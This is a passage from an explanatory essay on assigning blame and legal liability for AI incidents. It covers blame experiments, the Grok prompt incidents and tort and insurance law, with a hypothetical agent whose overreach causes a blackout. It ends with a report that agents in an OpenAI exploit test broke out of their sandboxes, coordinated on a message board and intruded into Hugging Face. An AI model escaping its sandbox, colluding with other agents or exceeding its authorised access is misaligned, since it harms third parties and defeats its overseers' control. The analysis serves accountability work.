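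In the third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. A human who chose to hack the bank got a cause rating of 92.7, compared with 79.5 for an AI that made the same choice. The gap was wider when the hacker was following orders, with ratings of 84.4 for the human and 62.2 for the AI. Carro and Lagnado think people see an AI as less free to refuse. That could be a sensible reason to treat the two differently, but an investigator should check whether the particular system could have refused.

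The fourth study added the developer. When Brown's request was harmless, this lowered his cause rating from 50.9 in the second study to 38.1 but did not significantly change the AI's. His rating fell even though the new story also had him go shopping and leave the AI unsupervised, which ought to have counted against him. When he had ordered the crime, the developer's presence did not significantly change his cause or blame ratings.

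The fifth study described the AI as two systems, a language model that planned the hack and an agent tool that carried it out. When the request was harmless, Brown's cause rating was 25.0, about half his rating when the story described a single system. Participants rated everyone on separate scales, so adding a second system did not automatically lower his score. With Shapley shares, the arithmetic itself produces a similar drop when one factor is split in two.

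These comparisons between studies are weaker than those within one, because they involve different groups of people and slightly different stories. The fall from 50.9 to 38.1 only just reached statistical significance. In one story the developer released the system early to outpace competitors, but participants could blame only Brown, the AI or the developer, not the market. The experiments therefore don't show how people weigh a structural factor against misalignment and misuse.

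### From stories to investigators and juries

Other experiments show people shifting responsibility towards humans. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which about 1,800 people read about a bank's lending team that had made a harmful mistake. Participants held a human team member 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI than when it was another human. This held even when they had to imagine being that team member.

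This seems to contradict the high ratings for the AI in Carro and Lagnado's first study, but they told readers exactly who had decided what in the stories, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues left it unclear. An investigator may therefore lean towards blaming a human before anyone has read the logs, and towards blaming the AI once the logs show that it chose the harmful step.

A court also cannot hold an AI system at fault, which makes the jurors' task harder. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of unintended harm, such as an AI deleting a company's data. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim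 or the user instead of the company that had deployed it. Much of this was rescaling, with everyone's share growing in proportion, but in 27% the victim or user took on more fault than rescaling would explain.

The same participants rarely adjusted their findings to change who would pay. After learning about a rule under which a small change in fault could decide the whole payment, they moved their findings across the rule's threshold in 10 of 258 judgements, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that had not learned of such a rule. Those who crossed it tended to give new factual reasons or none. Under a rule that gives nothing to a victim with half the fault, one participant cut the victim's share from 50% to 49% and otherwise repeated the earlier explanation almost word for word.

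Such studies cannot show how often real investigators or juries go wrong, because the participants judged alone, in minutes, from a few paragraphs. Jurors hear witnesses and argue with each other, and investigators have to discover the facts that the participants were given. People who have operated a system may also judge it differently from people who have only read about it. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people supervised a simulated drone through ten critical situations, in a test of decision support that limited what they could do. The responsibility they assigned to the AI and its developer did not change between conditions.

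A story also has no correct rating, so a high score for the AI isn't an error in itself. The clearest sign of bias is a judgement that changes when the relevant facts stay the same. Brown did the same thing whether the story described one AI system or two components, so it is hard to justify rating him lower in one version than in the other.

### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation.

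One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. American news reports focused on the pilots. But Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not on this aircraft. The stall warning also stopped when the nose was dangerously high and started again whenever a pilot began to lower it.

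Elish traces part of the problem to certification. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes badly, the autopilot still counts as having worked correctly, so under these rules only the pilot can be at fault.

Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators escaped blame. They could not see the malfunction, and the public heard about it almost two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. She expects crumple zones to form when an accident gets immediate publicity and the operator appears to have been able to prevent it. Soon after the Uber crash in Arizona, the local police chief suggested that the company would probably not be at fault but did not rule out charges against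 the operator.

A few famous accidents can show that this happens, but not how often. Elish also accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, so an investigator shouldn't automatically clear the nearest human of blame. Suppose an engineer on the night shift at the power company had two minutes to disconnect the supply network and failed to. The investigator could put ten of her colleagues in a simulator with the same screens and the same two minutes. If nine of them also failed, the alarm or the procedure would explain the failure better than her carelessness would.

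### The accident model shapes the causes

The methods professional investigators use to guard against snap judgements bring their own assumptions. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals. Each contained an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. The paper concluded that the causes an investigation finds reflect its model, and that these causes typically become the list of things to fix.

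Bias can enter before anyone weighs the evidence. If a manual for AI incidents has headings only for the user and the model, it gives investigators no reason to request release calendars. Cedergren and Petersen argue in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations* (2011) that rules for where to stop tracing causes are partly arbitrary, and that investigators often adopt their method's assumptions without stating them.

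Changing the method doesn't always change the result much. *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (Underwood and Waterson, 2013) applied three methods, including AcciMap and STAMP, to a fatal train derailment at Grayrigg in England, and found that all three covered the system as a whole. But the analysis used an official report that already covered track workers, managers and regulators, so it could not show how each method would have guided the collection of evidence. The paper also describes how simple cause-and-effect models can lead investigators to wrongly blame front-line staff, while a rigid search for organisational failings can lead them to blame senior managers for everything.

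### Who gains from each label

The people who supply the evidence often care what the finding is. In the power-company case, almost everyone involved would prefer a particular answer.

| Party | Finding that would suit it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Misuse, or mislabelled records | It can keep selling the agent |
| Gang members on trial | Misalignment | They ordered only the attack on the billing computers |
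| Power company | Misuse or misalignment | Attention moves away from its linked networks |
| Households that lost power | Negligence by the developer | The gang probably cannot pay them |
| Campaigners for a pause in AI development | Misalignment or competitive pressure | Either supports slowing every developer down |
| Campaigners for limits on access | Misuse | Stricter checks on customers look more urgent |
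| Regulator | Anything except weak regulation | It had never required the overreach test |

A claim can be true even if it helps the party making it. The gang members, for example, are right that they never ordered the spread. Such a claim still needs support from someone else's evidence, and a regulator whose own rules are in question should let another body examine those rules.

The chatbot Grok shows how much can depend on a developer's first explanation. On 14 May 2025, Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began answering unrelated questions with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes one user who had asked about a baseball player's salary. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt. Bloomberg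 Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI said someone had bypassed its review process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

SpaceDaily reported that Grok told one user its creators at xAI had instructed it to raise the subject. A chatbot's account of itself is weak evidence, but xAI also said that somebody had given Grok an instruction. The two accounts differed on whether xAI had approved it. Blame lay with the company if it had approved the instruction and otherwise with one employee, but outsiders could not tell which without the change log and the name of whoever made the edit.

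Even if xAI's account was accurate, it left out an organisational cause. The company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). A second such change within months suggests that its controls were weak. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

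On 8 July, Grok began posting antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. The next day Musk attributed part of the cause to users, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate, CBS News reported. But xAI had already removed an instruction from Grok's prompt on the 8th, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the company blamed an update containing "deprecated code" later that week. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's statement that an instruction to follow the "tone and context" of users had made Grok echo hateful posts.

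The May diagnosis led mainly to checks against unauthorised edits, which would do little to stop a harmful update that the company had approved. The July repair was also better evidence than the first July explanation, because it showed what xAI's engineers thought needed changing.

### Checks a team can run

Independent coding works for a single disaster as well as for a register, if the coders label the factors before they discuss the file. A larger team can also test for the effects that Carro and Lagnado found by telling half the coders that "the agent" entered the supply systems and the other half that "the language model and its tools" did. If the first group rates the gang's contribution at 60 out of 100 on average and the second at 35, the wording may be influencing them. With only a few coders, the gap could also be chance, so the team should swap the versions and repeat the test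 with new people. An outside reviewer would also help, provided the developer cannot veto publication, as Anthropic could with one of METR's reviews.

The team should set its test of causation, list of factors and stopping rule in advance, and decide what each replay result would mean. For the power-company agent, the team could have agreed that if the agent still spread in at least 30 of 50 replays with corrected records, this would count against the records as the main explanation. Nobody could then have raised the threshold to 45 after the agent spread in 40. People who estimate percentages should not know which figures would trigger a payment, because knowing could bias them, as it may have biased the juror who knew and moved from 50% to 49%.

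EZ-pdh's training course *Accident and Operational Safety Analysis Help* warns that starting from a single hypothesis can lead investigators to ignore evidence that doesn't fit it. One remedy is to have a different person argue for each label and name the evidence that would defeat it. The advocate for misalignment would cite the replays, but would have to concede if the agent stopped spreading when engineers started the replays earlier. The advocate for competitive pressure would cite the manager's email, but would have to concede if the decision to cancel the test came before the rival's announcement. Another person should argue that the records misled the agent, since this explanation fits none of the three usual labels. The team should still give each case a probability, so that a weak case doesn't look as good as a strong one.

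Finally, a revised report should appear on the date promised in the first, with the original estimates still visible. In the power-company case, the revised report would show the 73% probability of a learned disposition beside the original 40%. Anthropic's September reassessment was useful partly because readers could compare it with the July diagnosis. If a developer doesn't keep its first explanation available after replacing it, nobody can check how reliable its early diagnoses usually are.

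## Dividing legal liability

An investigator can report that several factors caused the blackout, but a court has to decide who pays. It usually asks, in order, whether each defendant's conduct was a factual cause, whether the harm falls within the scope of that defendant's liability, whether the harm can be split into separate parts, and how to divide responsibility for any harm that can't be split. Suppose the households and businesses that lost power sue the gang, the developer and the power company, which had linked its billing and supply networks.

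### Factual cause

The claim against the developer would probably be for negligence. According to Lawfare, AI developers already have a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage property. The claimants would have to show that skipping the overreach test breached this duty and that running it would more likely than not have prevented the blackout.

Claimants have an easier task than the investigator because they don't have to prove why the developer skipped the test. The earlier estimates gave a 43% chance that competitive pressure was a but-for cause. To decide whether the skipped test was one, the court needs only three of those figures: an 80% chance that the test would have revealed the fault, a 90% chance that the developer would have acted on it, and a 70% chance that the gang would have found no substitute agent. Multiplied together, they give a probability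 barely above the 50% threshold. If the court refuses to let the developer argue that the gang could have used a rival's equally faulty product, the 70% figure no longer applies and the probability rises to 72%.

Where causes overlap, many American courts ask whether the conduct was a *substantial factor* in the harm. California's standard jury instructions define this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and that is more than remote or trivial. The test can cover two fires that merge, but it gives juries little guidance on what counts as substantial. The American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarise the law for judges, dropped the test from its latest Restatement on causation. The replacement counts each of several acts as a cause if each would have been enough by itself to produce the harm, which is close to the NESS test.

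Claimants may not need to explain how the agent works. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior gives the example of an autonomous car that runs a red light. A court can infer fault from that fact without examining the car's data. The inference is harder for the blackout, because mislabelled records could have misled an agent with no defects.

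### When a crime cuts off liability

A *superseding cause* is a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad*, a 1910 Kentucky case, a railway spilled petrol and a man lit the vapour. The court held that the railway would be liable if the man had been careless, but not if he had acted maliciously. The same rule would relieve an AI developer of liability when a user's malicious act caused the disaster.

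American courts have since narrowed the rule. If conduct was careless because a crime was likely, the crime doesn't excuse it. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), an intruder attacked a tenant in the hallway of a Washington apartment building. The building had a doorman when she moved in, but the landlord had let security lapse while crime there was rising. The court held the landlord liable.

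The power company can therefore hardly use the gang's crime as a defence, because keeping intruders out of the supply systems is the main reason to separate the networks. The developer has a better argument. It could say that the overreach test was designed to protect honest customers from an agent that wanders, not to stop extortion. But the agent entered systems that nobody had told it to enter, which is the kind of harm the test should prevent. In the replays, the agent usually spread even when an authorised maintenance job replaced the gang's order, so the danger didn't depend on a crime.

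*The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* describes a dispute about how far the doctrine should protect AI companies. Some developers act as though it shields them. Tesla, for example, pointed to the driver's conduct after a fatal crash in 2016. Some commentators, however, expect the doctrine to give software developers no protection. Neither view seems right for the blackout, because whether the doctrine offers protection there depends on which danger made skipping the test careless.

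### From fault to payment

A court next asks whether it can separate the harm into parts with different causes. Suppose restoring the billing computers cost $20 million and the blackout caused another $900 million of harm. The agent would have disabled the billing computers even if it had gone no further, so skipping the overreach test did not cause the $20 million loss. The $900 million is indivisible because the gang's order and the fault together caused every household's loss of power.

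For indivisible harm, most American courts use *comparative fault*, in which the jury assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility. Under the Restatement, juries are to consider both the strength of the causal connection and the nature of the conduct, including what the person knew or intended. These percentages therefore differ from Shapley shares, which leave intent out. Only parties that can bear fault receive a percentage. If the jury gives the gang 50%, the developer 35% and the power company 15%, the agent's overreach has no percentage of its own and counts, if at all, towards the developer's.

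The gang has no money. What the victims receive then depends on which of several rules the state uses.

| Rule | Developer | Power company | Not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $315 million | $135 million | $450 million |
| Reallocation of the gang's share | $630 million | $270 million | Nothing |
| Joint and several liability | Up to $900 million | Up to $900 million | Nothing, if either can pay |
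| California's mixed rule, with $300 million for non-economic harm | Up to $705 million | Up to $645 million | $150 million |

Under *several liability*, each defendant pays only its own percentage, so the victims bear the insolvent gang's half of the loss. *Reallocation* divides that half between the two solvent defendants in the ratio 35 to 15, which raises their shares to 70% and 30%. Under *joint and several liability*, a victim can collect the full amount from either solvent defendant, which can then seek a contribution from the other.

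In California, liability is joint and several for economic losses such as medical bills and damaged property, but only several for non-economic harm such as pain and suffering. If $600 million of the loss were economic, the developer could owe all of that plus 35% of the remaining $300 million.

Several liability makes the victims, who did nothing wrong, bear the loss when the gang can't pay. It also gives the developer a strong reason to argue for misuse, because every ten percentage points of fault that its lawyers shift to the gang saves it $90 million and costs the victims the same amount. Although joint and several liability can look unfair to the power company, which might pay the whole $900 million for 15% of the fault, the victims would lose nothing under it.

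Some courts won't compare a criminal's fault with carelessness. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), about a shooting in a Wal-Mart car park, Florida's Supreme Court held that a jury should not reduce a careless business's liability by assigning part of the fault to the gunman it had failed to guard against. The legislature reversed this for property owners in 2023. If a court left the gang out of the percentages for the same reason, the developer would pay $630 million and the power company $270 million, even under several liability.

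### When nobody can prove whose product did it

Courts have made exceptions for claimants who can show that every defendant was careless but not which one hurt them.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters in California fired carelessly toward a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not tell whose gun it came from. The court made each hunter prove that the pellet was not his, and held both liable because neither could. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy could not identify the makers decades later. The same court let them sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market, and made each liable in proportion to its share unless it could show that it had not supplied the drug.

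English judges faced this problem in asbestos cases. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after breathing asbestos dust at several employers, and doctors could not establish which employer's dust had caused it. The House of Lords held that materially increasing the risk was enough to establish causation. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), it limited each employer's liability to its contribution to the risk. Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma within months, but the proportional rule still applies to some other diseases.

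These rules would matter if two developers' agents had been in the power company's network that night and somebody had deleted the logs. Suppose the first developer has 60% of the market and the second has 40%. The first developer's agent spreads in 45 of 50 replays, and the second's spreads in 15 of 50.

| Approach | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| *Summers* | Liable for everything | Liable for everything |
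| *Sindell* | 60% | 40% |
| *Barker* | 75% | 25% |

*Sindell* is a poor fit because it assumes the products are equally dangerous. DES was much the same whoever made it, but one of these agents spreads three times as often as another. *Barker* fits better, though no court is bound to extend it from asbestos to software. All three approaches require proof that each defendant was at fault or exposed the victim to the danger, so a developer whose agent behaved properly in every replay should not be liable. In an ordinary case with one suspected source, these exceptions are unnecessary, and a court may ask only whether the defendant more than doubled the risk.

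### Deepwater Horizon and Benavides v. Tesla

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers and starting an enormous oil spill. Judge Carl Barbier of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana divided the fault among three companies in his *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014). According to Courthouse News, he gave 67% to BP, which was in charge of the well; 30% to Transocean, which owned the rig; and 3% to Halliburton, which supplied the cement. He called BP's conduct reckless and the other two companies' conduct negligent.

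The 67% share of fault the judge assigned to BP reflects both its role in the explosion and how badly the judge thought it had behaved, so it doesn't measure how much of the explosion BP caused. It also didn't determine the final bill, because BP had agreed by contract to cover certain claims against the other two companies, and the judge enforced those agreements. In 2015 BP settled with the federal government and five Gulf states for about $20.8 billion.

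*Benavides v. Tesla* is more closely related to AI and remains unresolved. In April 2019, George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour while reaching for a phone he had dropped. The car had Autopilot, which helps with steering and speed. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

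The verdict required Tesla to pay $243 million. About $43 million of that was its third of the compensation, since under several liability it owed only its own share, and the other $200 million was punitive damages. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that in February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

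The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists three defects the claimants allege: Autopilot could operate on roads it wasn't suited to, no camera checked that the driver was watching, and the car did not brake automatically for hazards outside its lane. The Chamber answers that the missing features were not standard in 2019, that braking for objects beside the road could itself cause crashes, and that the driver, McGee, was overriding the system by pressing the accelerator.

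The last point is an argument about factual cause, and it is strong if a camera or a limit on where Autopilot worked would have made no difference to a man looking for his phone. But the claimants argue that the car encouraged his inattention and that the missing features would have interrupted it. On that theory, the driver's carelessness can't excuse Tesla, for the same reason that the intruder's crime didn't excuse the landlord in *Kline*. Judging by its figures, the jury accepted both arguments to some extent.

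The punitive award is more vulnerable on appeal. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, and the Chamber objects that $200 million is almost five times the compensatory damages Tesla owes. If the appeal court removed only the punitive award, Tesla would still owe about $43 million and bear 33% of the blame.

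Juries can assign the same company very different shares of fault. WLRN's *Appeals court says Tesla only 1% responsible in lawsuit* (2025) reports that Tesla's share was 1% in another Florida case, in which an 18-year-old crashed one of its cars at 116 miles per hour. That claimant's appeal concerned the design of the battery, not Autopilot, so comparing the two percentages shows little.

### Misuse as a defence

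In product liability law, "misuse" covers any use the maker did not intend, even if the user meant no harm or was the only person hurt. California treats misuse as a complete defence only if the use was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce what a claimant recovers, through comparative fault.

*Raine v. OpenAI* could test where that line runs. Adam Raine, a California teenager, killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his family sued for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. OpenAI denied responsibility. It argued that any harm came at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to a report at the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI added that its terms prohibited asking for advice about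 self-harm.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Carrier Management (2025). Investigators likewise ask whether a system did something the user requested or something its design made likely.

OpenAI's terms of use seem to help its defence less than one might expect. A company that forbids a particular use has usually considered it, which makes the use harder to call unforeseeable. The terms are better evidence of comparative fault, though a jury may hesitate to assign much fault to a teenager in distress. The defence also has to hold up on causation. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) expects similar suits to depend on causation and the facts of each case.

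No court has yet decided whether the defence works in *Raine*. In February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI in California and paused them until a trial judge was assigned (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists *Raine* among the cases. In April a judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate federal suit about a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

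Misuse would be an easy defence for the developer of the power-company agent if the gang sued, but it is much weaker against the households. They never used the agent, so they have no misuse of their own to count against them, and it is foreseeable that criminals would be interested in software that can break into networks.

### Blaming the AI in California

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts notes that the rule covers the whole supply chain, from the company that trained a model to the business that deployed it.

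The rule was partly a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant who had succeeded with this argument. It cites Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity" after the chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about a discount. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

Business groups worried that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system's behaviour. The final text addresses this by letting defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. It doesn't create strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness), and claimants must still prove every part of their case.

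So the developer could not tell a California jury that the agent, rather than the company, caused the blackout. It could say that mislabelled records misled the agent, that the gang gave the order, or that nobody could have foreseen the spread. The last argument is close to the forbidden one, because the same logs may support both "the agent acted on its own" and "we could not have predicted what the agent would do". The difference is that a jury hearing the second claim can ask what testing would have revealed, and this developer had cancelled the test. Judges may have to decide case by case which argument a developer is making.

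A finding of misalignment helps claimants more than defendants. There is a 73% probability that a learned disposition explains the spread. The developer built that disposition and can no longer present it as someone else's.

### The European rule on third parties

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and counts software as a product. Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability does not fall because a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. Only the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom that person is responsible, can reduce it. The recitals give the example of a third party who exploits a weakness in a product's cybersecurity.

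If the agent was defective, an injured household could recover its whole loss from the developer, despite the gang's 50% share of responsibility and the power company's 15%. The developer could then try to recover some of that money from the gang and the power company under national law.

But the directive covers much less of the $900 million. Only natural persons can claim, so a factory that lost a week's production would get nothing. They can claim only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, and not for property or data they use purely for work. If $200 million of the total qualified, the developer would owe all of it, compared with $70 million under several liability at 35%.

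Claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive eases this with presumptions, all of which the developer can rebut. A court must presume a defect if the damage came from an "obvious malfunction" during reasonably foreseeable use. This may not help the households, because the recitals limit foreseeable use to what could result from lawful behaviour, which excludes extortion. The presumption for cases of excessive technical difficulty would help them more. It requires a claimant to show only that a defect or causal link is likely, and under the recitals, explaining the inner workings of an AI system can count as such a difficulty.

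The developer could escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. That defence would fail if the test the developer cancelled reveals the defect when run on the preserved agent now. If no test could have found the defect, the defence might succeed in Germany but not in Finland, whose draft law omits it, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025).

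Member states must apply the rules to products that first reach the market on or after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs an agent already on sale before that date, even if the disaster happens later, unless someone substantially modifies the agent in the meantime. National laws are late. Freeman and colleagues report in an update that by August, Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted theirs and eight other countries had published bills. On 4 December, Januschewsky (2026) found in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's parliament still had no government bill. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, business groups want the Commission to explain the presumptions before national courts interpret them in different ways.

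A companion directive would have covered AI harm under negligence law, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Parliament split over whether to revive it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialist and Green members want a new liability act, while the centre-right thinks the AI Act is enough.

### Reaching competitive pressure

A court can't assign any of the $900 million to competitive pressure, because nobody can sue a market. The rival isn't liable either, since it only planned a launch and owed the households no duty to hold back. The law can address competitive pressure only by holding liable the people who gave in to it, or through rules that bind every competitor.

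Negligence depends on whether the developer's choice was reasonable. In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that failing to take a precaution is careless if the precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented, meaning the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose that a 12-day delay for the test would have cost the developer $5 million in a quiet market, but $30 million with a rival about to launch. The managers estimated a 1% chance that skipping the test would allow a $900 million disaster that the test would have prevented, so the expected harm was $9 million. Under Hand's rule, their estimate makes skipping the test careless in the quiet market but reasonable in the race.

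That result should worry a regulator because it means competition can lower the standard of care, but there are two answers to it. First, the law uses the estimate a reasonable developer would have made. The engineers' warnings justified an estimate of 20%, or $180 million, which makes skipping the test careless in either market. Second, most of the extra $25 million is sales that would have gone to the rival. Those sales are not a loss to society, so a court weighing costs to everyone should largely leave them out.

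Following industry custom isn't a complete defense either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry can lag behind reasonable care. The Chamber also appeals to custom in *Benavides* when it argues that certain features were not standard in 2019, though Florida law does give some weight to the state of the art.

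Evidence of commercial pressure can also make a defendant's conduct look worse. Trade Only Today reports that BP was $60 million over budget and 54 days behind schedule when it ignored questionable test results, and the judge found gross negligence. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, the *Raine* complaint links OpenAI's design choices to "market dominance" and to a rise in its valuation from $86 billion to $300 billion. These are the family's allegations, and a motive to hurry doesn't prove that anyone skipped a particular precaution.

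Punitive damages should be the strongest remedy here, because they can take away the profit from a rushed release. Judge Barbier thought BP's conduct bad enough to deserve them, but he could not award them. Precedent in his region generally protects a company from punitive damages unless its senior managers took part in the misconduct or approved it. This rule does not cover the many small decisions by lower-level staff through which pressure often works. In the power-company case, the outcome would depend largely on the seniority of the manager who moved the release date.

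Strict liability would avoid the argument about reasonableness. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model bill that would impose it on developers of frontier models for catastrophic harm. The thresholds are 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The blackout would probably meet the last one. Every frontier developer would then have to consider the cost of disasters when deciding how fast to proceed, but the effect would be limited for a company that could not pay for the disaster.

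Ramakrishnan raises a different objection, that fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own systems. A developer that runs an overreach test and finds a fault has created evidence against itself. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate and that governments need to set rules in advance. This seems right for the skipped test, because a law requiring it before every release would also have bound the rival, and the developer would not have had to choose between running the test and keeping its market.

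*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes another option, a no-fault scheme that compensates victims quickly without attributing blame. It would suit households that cannot wait years for a verdict. But it would do little to slow a race between AI developers unless they paid into it according to the risk they pose.

### Insurance for mixed causes

Insurers divide causes differently from courts in negligence cases, because the policy's wording comes first. Suppose the power company has a policy that covers software malfunction but excludes criminal cyberattacks. Both the agent's overreach and the gang's order were necessary for the blackout.

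| Rule | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|
| The predominant cause decides | Paid if the court picks the overreach, refused if it picks the gang |
| One covered cause is enough | Paid |
| An exclusion defeats a covered cause of equal importance | Refused |
| The policy excludes losses to which an attack contributed in any way | Refused, except for damage that the malfunction had already done alone |

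California's Supreme Court has used two of these rules. In *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973), a driver had filed down the trigger of his pistol. When he drove off the road, the gun fired and injured a passenger. His home insurance covered the careless filing but excluded driving, and the court made the insurer pay because one covered cause was enough. In *Garvey v. State Farm* (1989), the court chose the predominant cause rule for damage to the policyholder's own property. English courts, following *Wayne Tank* (1974), generally don't require the insurer to pay if one of the combined causes is excluded.

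In 2005, Hurricane Katrina tested the last rule in the table. Home insurance in Mississippi covered wind but excluded flooding, and many policies also excluded water damage "regardless of any other cause" that contributed. Wind and water both hit thousands of houses. In *Leonard v. Nationwide* (2007), a federal appeals court upheld such a clause, and a couple whose house had flooded received about $1,200 for the damage caused by wind alone.

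Two years later, in *Corban v. USAA*, Mississippi's Supreme Court limited the effect of these clauses. It reasoned that once wind has damaged part of a house, the owner has suffered an insured loss, and later water damage cannot cancel it. If wind did $60,000 of damage to a $200,000 house before the sea destroyed the rest, the insurer owes $60,000. Engineers and weather experts then had to argue about the hour-by-hour order of events, often for houses where only a concrete slab remained.

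Katrina also led to a dispute over whether the underlying cause of a flood affects insurance coverage. Homeowners in New Orleans argued that the flood exclusion in their policies applied only to natural floods, and that negligently built flood walls had caused theirs. A federal appeals court disagreed in 2007, ruling that the exclusion applied because water had flooded the houses, whatever had let it in. An insurer could use the same reasoning after an AI disaster. If the policy excludes cyberattacks, showing that a race between developers put the faulty agent on sale probably won't get the blackout covered.

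The timing rule in *Corban* would be easier to apply to the power company's losses than to damage to a coastal house, if someone kept the logs. But the gang's order preceded everything the agent did, so the malfunction may not have caused any damage on its own. The power company would then recover nothing from this policy, although the same blackout could still cost it $135 million or more in court.

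## A worked case: the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

The blackout is invented, so its facts are clear enough for exact arithmetic. The same procedure gives a rougher result for a real incident, the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

### What happened

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Each exercise gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve hidden data. The agents worked in sandboxes, computers that OpenAI meant to keep separate from the internet and from each other, but the agents could install software from a shared server. From 8 July, they misused that server to exchange messages and reach the internet.

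Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR and Redwood Research. They counted about 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, using login credentials exposed on the internet and previously unknown flaws in the platform's software. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories.

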